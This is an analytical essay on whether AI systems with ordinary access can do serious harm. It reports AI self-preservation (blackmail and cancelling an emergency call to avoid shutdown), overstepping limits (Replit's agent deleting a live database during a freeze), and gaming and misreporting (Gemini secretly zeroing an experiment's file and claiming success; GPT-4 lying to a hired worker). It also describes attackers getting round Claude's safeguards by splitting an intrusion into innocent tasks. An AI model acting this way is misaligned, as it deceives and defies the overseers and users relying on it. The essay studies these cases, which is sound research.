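Some outside observers suspect instead that Anthropic trained the model directly on attack tasks. They are guessing without inside information, but they have reasons. Attacks suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check whether a break-in succeeded, and the internet has a vast amount of free software to practise on. Anthropic already had the equipment for training coding agents. In recent years, sharp gains in a particular skill have also tended to follow focused training on it.

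A third possibility is that the model practised by accident. If a training task has a loophole and the model earns a high grade by getting round a restriction, the training algorithm rewards a small hack that nobody requested. Anthropic's flagged training tasks make this plausible. But the loopholes may have been few and easy to use, in which case the model would have learned to try such tricks more often without getting much better at difficult ones.

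If the skill is a by-product of general programming ability, it should rise roughly in line with that ability, and a model that never practised attacks should still get better at them as its other skills improve. If it comes from direct training, it should rise much faster than other skills, an equally strong model without that training should lag behind, and smaller models should catch up quickly once their developers train them on similar tasks. Epoch AI found that exploit development was well ahead of trend, which fits direct training slightly better, but it did not investigate where the skill came from. A large general improvement could have the same effect if it enabled the model to get through the last difficult stages of an attack.

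Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is the closest thing to a test of this question. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said it had avoided training the model directly on offensive cyber tasks. The company calls Opus 5 a general-purpose model whose cyber skill probably reflects general gains. On a 250-attempt version of the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 produced 22 working exploits, Opus 5 produced 131 and Mythos 5 produced 221. If Anthropic's account of the training is right, general improvement closed more than half the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

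Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding software faults, but was less successful at exploiting them. A separate Anthropic test asks a model to find a vulnerability in widely used free software without any hint about where to look, and then to exploit it. Opus 4.8 achieved at least a crash on 38.5% of the targets, Opus 5 on 79.4% and Mythos 5 on 80%. But Opus 5 took full control of only four targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Skill at finding faults can therefore develop somewhat separately from skill at exploiting them, even though the two tasks share most of the early work.

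The remaining gap in exploitation is harder to explain as a by-product of general ability, because in Anthropic's tests Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 in many other fields and beat it in some. Training that gave Mythos 5 practice at exploitation, on purpose or by accident, would explain the gap. But the UK AI Security Institute found the two models about equally capable in simulated network attacks, so the gap may be limited to certain kinds of exploit. Evidence about Mythos 5 is also only indirect evidence about Mythos Preview.

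The comparison also relies on the company's description of its own training. Opus 5 learned partly from text that other models had generated, and if any of those models were good at attacks, some of their skill may have passed to it. The starting point, Opus 4.8, may also be too low. ITPro reported that Anthropic had tried to reduce the cybersecurity performance of Opus 4.7 during training. If that effort also affected Opus 4.8, the gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 overstates how much general improvement can add to cybersecurity skill.

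Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing how many graded tasks required the model to find or exploit faults, how often the model earned a reward by getting round a restriction, and what its exploit scores were at several points during training. It describes the data for Mythos Preview only as a mix of public information, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". A steady rise in the scores while the model practised ordinary programming would strongly support the by-product explanation, but if they jumped when security tasks were added, direct training would be the better explanation. The cleanest experiment would be to train a second copy without the security tasks, but that would be expensive for a model of this size.

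Even proof of direct training would only partly support the strong reading. A company might train a model to write exploits so that its customers can find and repair their weakest software, which is the use Anthropic gives for Mythos Preview. That training would be deliberate but not intended for harm. A model can also still learn the skill when developers leave such tasks out. Anthropic says it left them out for Opus 5, and the model still produced 131 working exploits. Removing the rest of the skill would probably make the model worse at understanding and repairing programs, which is much of what customers pay for.

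## Can ordinary tools do serious harm?

A model that can write an exploit still needs a way to run it. On the strong reading, this requires a tool made for harm, so a company that connects an AI system only to its office software faces no risk of serious damage.

The most useful tools have no fixed purpose. A command line can list the files on a disk or erase them. A browser can open a train timetable or submit the form that closes a bank account. An e-mail account can send invitations or threats, and a payment function sends money to whatever account number someone enters. A tool's designer decides what kinds of input it accepts, but the particular input determines whether the result is helpful or harmful. Designers can make a tool safer by narrowing what it accepts, but narrow tools can't do much work.

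For this reason, a list of approved tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a local university, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) recommend judging agents by the actions open to them. They point out that several search tools may do the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read other people's proposed changes and save its own. Their list of actions includes paying money, issuing official statements and changing system settings. This list is more informative than a list of tools, but it covers each action separately, and harm can come from a sequence of actions.

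### Why approving each tool does not approve the combinations

Suppose a small firm sets up an agent as an office assistant. The agent is allowed to read the firm's mail, send mail, and pay invoices of up to $500. The owner considers each permission separately and approves all three, because reading mail changes nothing, the staff send mail all day, and the firm could survive losing $500.

A customer then writes to ask why his quotation is late. The agent searches the mailbox for his name and finds a thread in which two managers discuss the lowest price they would accept from him and mention that a colleague is away for cancer treatment. It sends a polite reply explaining the delay, with the thread attached. The agent has only read and sent mail, but it has given away the firm's bargaining position and exposed a colleague's medical history.

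The next week a fraudster sends an invoice for $480 that appears to come from the firm's office cleaners, with a note saying that they have changed banks. The agent finds earlier invoices for similar amounts and pays the new account. If it had written to the address on the invoice to check, the fraudster would have confirmed the details. Again the agent has taken only permitted steps, and because the $500 limit applies to each payment, 200 such invoices would cost the firm $96,000. The leak could also help the fraudster if the attached thread named the firm's suppliers.

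Human clerks make both mistakes. But an owner who gives a clerk the same three permissions also relies on the clerk's judgement not to repeat in one message what he read in another, and approving the tools does not provide that judgement.

Tool-by-tool approval can miss harm because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each action is acceptable on its own. For example, whether a message is a leak depends on both what the agent read and whom it then wrote to. Checking each action separately can't detect that combination. It can prevent the leak only by banning one of the two actions altogether, which would make an office assistant much less useful.

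The number of combinations also grows quickly. If an agent has *n* tools, and can use any of them at each of *k* steps, the number of possible sequences is *n*ᵏ. The office assistant's three tools allow 3⁶ = 729 sequences of six steps. Ten tools used in six steps allow

10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000,000 sequences.

Someone who approves ten tools also permits a million different sequences of six tool calls. That count ignores the inputs given to each tool. If each tool accepted just ten different inputs, there would be 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences. Developers also keep connecting agents to more tools.

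Most of the million sequences are harmless because they achieve nothing, and a reviewer can exclude many at once with a rule such as "send nothing outside the firm after opening a personnel file". But such a rule restricts how tools are combined, which the owner never considered when she approved them.

### Accident

The clearest case of serious damage from ordinary tools involved no AI. Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router ran out of control for about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, explained how in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

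The router still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to a different part of the program and did not test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 the firm wrote new code to replace the old function and reused the switch that had once turned that function on. A technician then copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked his work.

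When the market opened, customers' orders with the switch set to "yes" reached the eighth server and started the old function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

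Knight had built the router to make trades like these, and the damage came from repeating a permitted action far too many times. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. Senior employees then saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had linked the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Wiener's warning about speed applied here, because Knight's staff had less than an hour to step in.

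Knight settled the case without admitting or denying these findings. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm would pay $12 million.

A loss of $460 million is serious, so the strong reading fails for financial damage by software in general. The case is weaker evidence about everyday access, because direct access to the stock exchanges is much more powerful than a browser or a mail account. It also casts doubt on the idea that a system's track record reveals whether it is dangerous, since Knight had been using the router for at least seven years when an update led to the failure.

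An AI agent caused a smaller accident in July 2025. Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing it and had declared a "code freeze", meaning that the agent should change nothing without his approval. By his account, it still deleted his live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

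A coding agent needs to be able to change databases because most business software stores its data in them. The language that creates a table of records can also delete it. Replit had given the agent access to the live database while the agent was working on software still in development, and the freeze was only an instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that users had no way to enforce a freeze. He said the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted the complaint.

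The agent had output a message stating that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin tried the recovery function and got his data back. If he had believed the message, he might have lost the data for good. The agent also produced an apology that blamed panic, but a model's account of its own earlier behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, so it remains unclear why the agent ran the command. Replit later began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which put a technical barrier where there had been only an instruction.

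### Misuse

Nobody wanted the result in either accident, but someone who does want such a result can choose the harmful combination and use the AI system to carry it out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

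The attackers built software that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network, testing whether a password worked or extracting a table from a database. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, which were moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a fault, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

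The attackers deliberately exploited the same problem the office assistant faces. They got past a check on individual requests by making sure that none of them looked like an attack, much as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. According to Anthropic, the sustained pattern of activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Outside experts have questioned how independently it acted. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one security researcher who called the report a marketing stunt, and another who objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces others would need to check it. Anthropic says that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to verify its results. The percentage matters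 less here than the fact that a general programming agent took part in real intrusions.

The other tools in the operation were mostly free programs for penetration testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. In penetration testing, security staff attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. A defender of the strong reading can reasonably say that a password cracker is a tool for breaking in, whoever uses it, which makes this case less clear-cut than Knight's. Still, companies use password crackers to find their own weak passwords, and anyone can download one. The agent that combined these programs into an attack is a commercial product for programmers. Attackers who work this way have little need for a purpose-built cyberweapon.

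### A system's own choice

An agent might also choose to use its tools harmfully without being asked. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments by Aengus Lynch and colleagues on what they call agentic misalignment, in which an agent acts against the people it works for to reach a goal or avoid replacement.

The law professor Peter Salib describes the experiment in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025). The researchers told each of 16 models that a company was using it to manage e-mail. They let it read the company's messages and send its own, and usually gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The company and everyone in it were fictional. From the messages, the model could learn that an executive named Kyle was having an extramarital affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it. Nobody suggested using the affair against him. In the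 harmful runs, the model wrote to Kyle and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It needed only to read and send e-mail, two of the three permissions the office assistant had.

In a second scenario, an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential plans. Sharing them would serve the model's goal but harm its employer. All 16 models leaked the plans in some runs, from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. In a third scenario, Kyle was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. A cancel function like this has an innocent use in stopping false alarms.

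The next table shows how often five models used blackmail and how often they cancelled the emergency call. The blackmail rates come from VentureBeat, and the cancellation rates come from a chart that the software developer Simon Willison described.

| Model | Sent blackmail | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
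| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Some models did much better. GPT-4.5 Preview cancelled the call in 7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. In adapted versions of the test, OpenAI's o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and its o4-mini in 1%, according to Particle News, a news summary service. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model sent blackmail, and only one model leaked a document, in 1% of runs. The harmful messages were therefore a response to the situation rather than random errors.

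The situation was very artificial. In some versions, Kyle's colleagues had already tried and failed to change his mind, leaving the model few options besides blackmail or acceptance. Salib expects that many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. According to The Decoder, the 96% figure for Claude Opus 4 comes from a text-only version of the test, and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. Willison calls the emergency scenario "particularly contrived". Some models may also have recognised that they were in a test, but models that suspected this tended to behave better, so it doesn't easily explain the high rates. The experiments are good evidence that a mailbox is enough for an agent to make a serious threat, but poor evidence of how often agents in real offices would do so. Because Kyle was fictional, they also can't show how much damage the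 threat would have done.

Newer models mostly pass these tests. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in them. The company now thinks the older models failed largely because their safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and good behaviour in chat did not carry over reliably when the models could act as agents.

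A perfect score could mean that a model has learned the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, that Anthropic trained only two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 then scored close to zero for blackmail, but in situations very different from the test it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. In experiments, the team also got good results by training on a small set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas. Because those conversations did not resemble the test, that improvement is more likely to extend to new situations. Anthropic still says its checks can't rule out every case in which Claude might choose a catastrophic action.

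Outside evidence is limited. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, researchers repeated the blackmail and leak scenarios with four newer models from three companies. They saw no harmful action in 48 runs, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. They say a proper test needs harder, less widely known scenarios.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for such scenarios. In one, an agent at a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that would remove certain features from a model, and its project leader had overruled it. As the agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times secretly. In one run it replaced the file specifying what to remove with a file of zeros, so that nothing was removed, and then reported that the experiment had succeeded.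 It admitted the change only when the project leader asked directly. It needed only permission to edit files, which its job required. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, though most of them sometimes blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

Another scenario put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, the model sent 11 investors a misleading figure, drafted a reply that left out the payment, and deleted the line that recorded it. It refused when the founder asked it to rewrite board minutes to imply approval of the payment. Sending notices and tidying a spreadsheet are routine office tasks, and they concealed a fraud only in combination.

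Lynch and colleagues warn that they were deliberately searching for failures and had adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates do not rank the models fairly. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also mentioned that the scenario might be a test. They mention one real incident, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. The attack harmed one person's reputation at most, but it happened outside a laboratory and required only the ability to publish text.

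### The reply that somebody connected every tool

A defender of the original objection can reply that a person chose to connect each of these tools. Knight linked its router to the exchanges, Replit let its agent reach the live database, the spies supplied the scanners, and the researchers provided the mailbox in the experiments. The reply is correct, so most of this evidence does not count against the middle reading. Claude Code did enter networks without their owners' permission, but the people directing it wanted it there. Whether a system can gain access that nobody meant it to have is a separate question.

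This reply weakens the claim from "somebody must supply a harmful tool" to "somebody must supply a tool", because the people at Knight and Replit chose to connect their systems to ordinary trading and programming tools. The practical advice changes too. People can refuse to build weapons without giving up anything they need for their daily work, but they can't refuse to connect e-mail, files and payments without losing most of what makes an agent useful. They have to decide instead which combinations to allow and how to enforce the limits.

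The objector can still argue that these cases don't show ordinary tools doing serious damage. Knight's system had far more than everyday access, Lemkin recovered his data, the spies broke into only a few of their targets, and the blackmail took place in a simulation. Existing defences may therefore usually contain what an agent can do with a browser and a mailbox. But this argument depends on how well the defences work rather than on what the tools were made for.

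## Can a system that only produces text cause serious harm?

Suppose the office assistant loses its mailbox, its payment function and every other tool, and can only exchange messages with its users. A useful system can hardly have less access than this, because its answers are useless unless someone reads them. The best version of the objection is that conversation is an everyday form of access, too weak to cause serious damage.

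Text can affect the world through people in two ways. It can change what they believe or want, as an advertisement or a friend's advice does. It can also lead them to carry out a task without changing their views, because someone is paying them or because they asked for instructions and follow them. (Software can also run a model's text as commands, but then the system has tools.)

### Persuading people and paying them

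In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that an AI system could be dangerous even if it had mastered language but not robotics. It could get people to do harmful things on its behalf by forming a manipulative emotional connection with them or by paying them. He points out that some people are very suggestible, and that organised criminals would probably do well-paid work without knowing that an AI system was paying them. Disconnecting the system from every network would not fully solve the problem, because its messages could still influence the operators who read them.

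A text-only system has no money, so it could pay only if somebody gave it an account or agreed to pay on its behalf. The payment half of this argument therefore concerns a system with one more ordinary tool. Persuasion requires only conversation, but it depends on how easily people can be persuaded.

MIRI makes an older version of the argument about a machine far more intelligent than any person, kept in a "box" with no internet access. Its makers would be tempted to release it because it could do more for them with a connection. MIRI also expects such a machine to find more persuasive techniques than people can imagine, and adds that early experiments "do not inspire confidence". In the best-known experiments of this kind, one person played the machine and tried to talk another into releasing it. The players kept the transcripts private, so outsiders can't examine why some people agreed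 to release the machine.

MIRI's version needs a strong premise, that a clever enough system could win over particular people who have been warned about it. Bengio's needs only that somebody, somewhere, will agree. If one person in 1,000 would go along with a harmful request, and each decides independently, a system that asked 3,000 people would have a probability of

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

of finding at least one. The numbers are invented, but they show why a system that talks to a great many people does not need to be very persuasive.

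A system may not need to persuade anyone if people already intend to use its answers. Suppose researchers keep a very capable system in a sealed room with no network connection and ask it to design a cancer drug. If they manufacture the drug and give it to patients, the system's text affects thousands of people. This argument assumes that people can't check the answer well enough before using it. Clinical trials catch many of a drug's dangers but can miss harm that develops slowly. People could also refuse to use any answer they don't fully understand, but then they would lose much of the benefit of the system.

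### How persuasive are current systems?

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

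The human persuaders had strong incentives and included the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers from a professional canvassing firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second experiment after two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written at each point in their old conversations.

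| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI systems won mostly by writing more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. An AI system that had to pass as a human colleague, typing at a normal pace, might therefore have no advantage over a skilled person. Persuasion was also closely linked to the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or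 not they were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence. The researchers describe the AI system as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI system's lead of about 15 pence is reliable.

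When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor the AI system had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

These tasks were very different from harmful requests, since nobody asked the participants to break a rule, keep a secret or hurt anyone. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and many people are glad to give part of a small windfall to a respected charity. The experiments therefore don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They do make it harder to assume that human skill is the upper limit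 of persuasion by text.

Changing people's opinions requires less from each person than getting them to carry out a harmful request. A shift of two points could decide a close election if it lasted and reached enough voters, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. But most of those conversations aren't attempts to persuade, and campaigns would struggle to get voters to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, for mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. The models in their experiments were also following instructions to persuade, so the results are better evidence of what a campaign could do with such a system than of what a system would do unprompted.

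### Harm to the person in the conversation

A chatbot's words can also harm the person reading them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in federal court in Florida in October 2024, Megan Garcia alleges that the company's role-playing chatbot drew her 14-year-old son into an abusive emotional relationship before he died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged his isolation from his family and helped him plan his death.

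These complaints give only one side's account. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death in the second case. It told the court that the boy had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The parties in the Florida case agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court did not decide the question of cause.

Causation is hard to establish because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for the same reasons that put them at risk. With so many users, some would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, or a mildly protective one. A transcript can show that a reply was reckless, but not what the person would have done without it. A chatbot can still bear some responsibility without being the only cause, just as a person who encouraged a suicide can. Researchers can't ethically run an experiment that exposes vulnerable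 teenagers to harmful replies, but they could learn a good deal by comparing users before and after a company changed its safeguards, if companies gave them the data.

If the families are right, a conversation was enough to contribute to a death, even though nobody had built the chatbot to do that. The strong reading would then be false for serious harm to individuals. The systems would not have needed to plan or be skilled at deception, since habitually agreeing with a user in despair can be dangerous.

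### Hiring people to act

The most famous example of an AI system getting a person to act for it comes from tests that ARC Evals, a group then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, ran on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The model was trying to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. It needed a person to solve the puzzles for it, so it used TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. According to Boing Boing's *GPT-4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the worker jokingly asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

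The researchers did much of the work. The model had no working web browser, so a researcher acted as one and copied its messages into the TaskRabbit chat. The published transcript also shows a researcher stepping in when the model proposed delegating another CAPTCHA to a copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, argues that a fair tester would have stopped the run there. According to the essay, the researcher instead sent the model back to the worker, the model gave its false excuse only after that, and the page timed out before the model could log in.

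The test is good evidence that a 2023 model could write a plausible lie to a worker, who believed it, but it does little to show that the model could have hired and managed someone by itself.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents search for workers, post jobs and arrange payment through a direct software connection, without a researcher as intermediary. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* judged it probably a gimmick, and one early job offered $100 to hold up a sign announcing that an AI had paid for it. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports a more practical use, in which an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

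*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine were posted through the software connections rather than the ordinary web page. A person can use the same connections, so this doesn't prove that an AI system wrote them. But one account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, and some jobs told workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the poster's computer could read.

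Some of the jobs looked abusive, such as opening batches of e-mail accounts, impersonating a software engineer in job interviews, and registering with cryptocurrency exchanges through referral links. Another required the worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them face to face. The paper's totals for abusive jobs are inconsistent, with 35 across its categories but 51 in a later test. Many were posted through the ordinary web page, and a human fraudster could have posted any of those. Workers couldn't reliably tell whether a poster was a person or an AI, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 who had used the software connections.

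By the end of May the market had grown. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from two rival sites combined, and found 779 that described a real task. Nearly half of the 779 tasks required someone to act in the physical world. RentAHuman now labelled more of its posters as agents or bots, but these posted only 72 of the 779 tasks, under 20 names. Of the 981 listings, 531 had already been cancelled.

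RentAHuman now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, but that number doesn't measure how much work gets done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, says other studies need to replicate the early findings across sites and over time before anyone generalises about how common abuse is. So far, the evidence shows that software can offer strangers money for physical tasks and that some posters ask for shady ones, but it doesn't show that an AI system has caused serious harm this way.

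### How much protection do people provide?

A sceptic can reply that hiring people is a poor substitute for acting directly, because people are slow, make mistakes, and can go to the police. The hiring figures support this. Mehta and Deshkumar counted about 12,000 places for workers across the 303 jobs, and posters had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of them, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The employers were unreliable too. One of the two researchers did a small task and was never paid, and the reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

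A plan is less likely to succeed the more people it needs. If ten workers each do their part correctly 80% of the time, all ten succeed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A system can improve those odds by checking the work and hiring replacements. Checking is already routine on RentAHuman, where YeckehZaare found that 37% of tasks included a request for a photograph as proof. But each replacement takes time and money and adds another potential witness. A slow plan also gives people a chance to intervene, which the staff at Knight Capital hardly had.

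The risk of being reported is a strong protection against obviously harmful requests. In the earlier example, a system had to ask 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of finding one who would agree. If one in 100 of those who refused told the authorities, there would be about 30 reports, quite possibly before anyone agreed. A system would do better to approach people who are already willing to commit crimes, as Bengio suggests, though they may cheat it or turn out to be police officers.

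This protection weakens when the request looks innocent. One worker can open an account, a second can photograph a building and a third can deliver a parcel, without any of them seeing anything to report. The spies who used Claude Code got past its safeguards similarly, by giving it one small job at a time. Skilled or dangerous work, such as making a pathogen in a laboratory, is harder to disguise.

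A hiring site can look for suspicious jobs more systematically than a worker can. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any job that moves the conversation to a private messaging service. Among the 303 jobs, the rules flagged 51 that the researchers considered abusive and only one that was harmless. The researchers expect a careful poster to evade such rules by rewording the request. A site could also compare all the jobs from one account to see what they would accomplish together, but it would miss a plan spread over several accounts or sites.

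## Can a system gain access that nobody gave it, and why would it?

A system that can only exchange messages depends on people to act for it. A system with a few tools might be able to widen its own access, for instance by getting from a closed test network onto the internet. This is impossible on the middle reading, where an AI system can use only the access someone chose to give it. The best version of the objection needs a slightly weaker premise, that a system cannot obtain much more power than people grant it.

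A model that can write exploits might never use them against its own computing environment unless something in its task or training led it to. Since the 2000s, theorists have argued that almost any goal could lead a model to do this.

### Why access helps with almost any goal

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He identified several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them, including protecting itself, acquiring resources and using them efficiently. More money, computing power or running time usually helps a system achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, so a system that chooses its actions well will tend to acquire them.

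The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so people can't count on a very intelligent system to share their aims. His instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental subgoals, which are worth having because they help with many different final goals, as money does for people. Bostrom's examples are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested that even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

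Access to computers fits the same pattern, because an internet connection helps an agent find information, run programs and contact people, whatever its task is. If an agent has to answer a question and the answer isn't in the files it can read, it has a reason to seek access to other files. It can have that reason without valuing access for its own sake or caring what happens to itself.

### Why the path with more options usually wins

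A small case makes the reasoning more exact. An agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single outcome, A. The right path is equally long and leads to a junction where the agent can choose B, C or D. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals might treat the values of the four outcomes as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the most valuable. The right path is best whenever that outcome is B, C or D, so

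P(right path is best) = 3/4.

With *n* outcomes on the right, the probability that the best outcome for a randomly chosen goal is on the right is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes. If A represents being switched off and the other outcomes represent things a running system could do, most randomly chosen goals are better served by staying on, even if the agent has no fear of being switched off.

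The result depends on the agent being able to choose at the junction. If chance picked B, C or D instead, and the distribution was symmetric, the probability that the right path is better would be only 1/2.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a numerical reward in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest possible total reward. Later rewards can count for less in that total, because a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

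They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible sets of rewards:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the starting state. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

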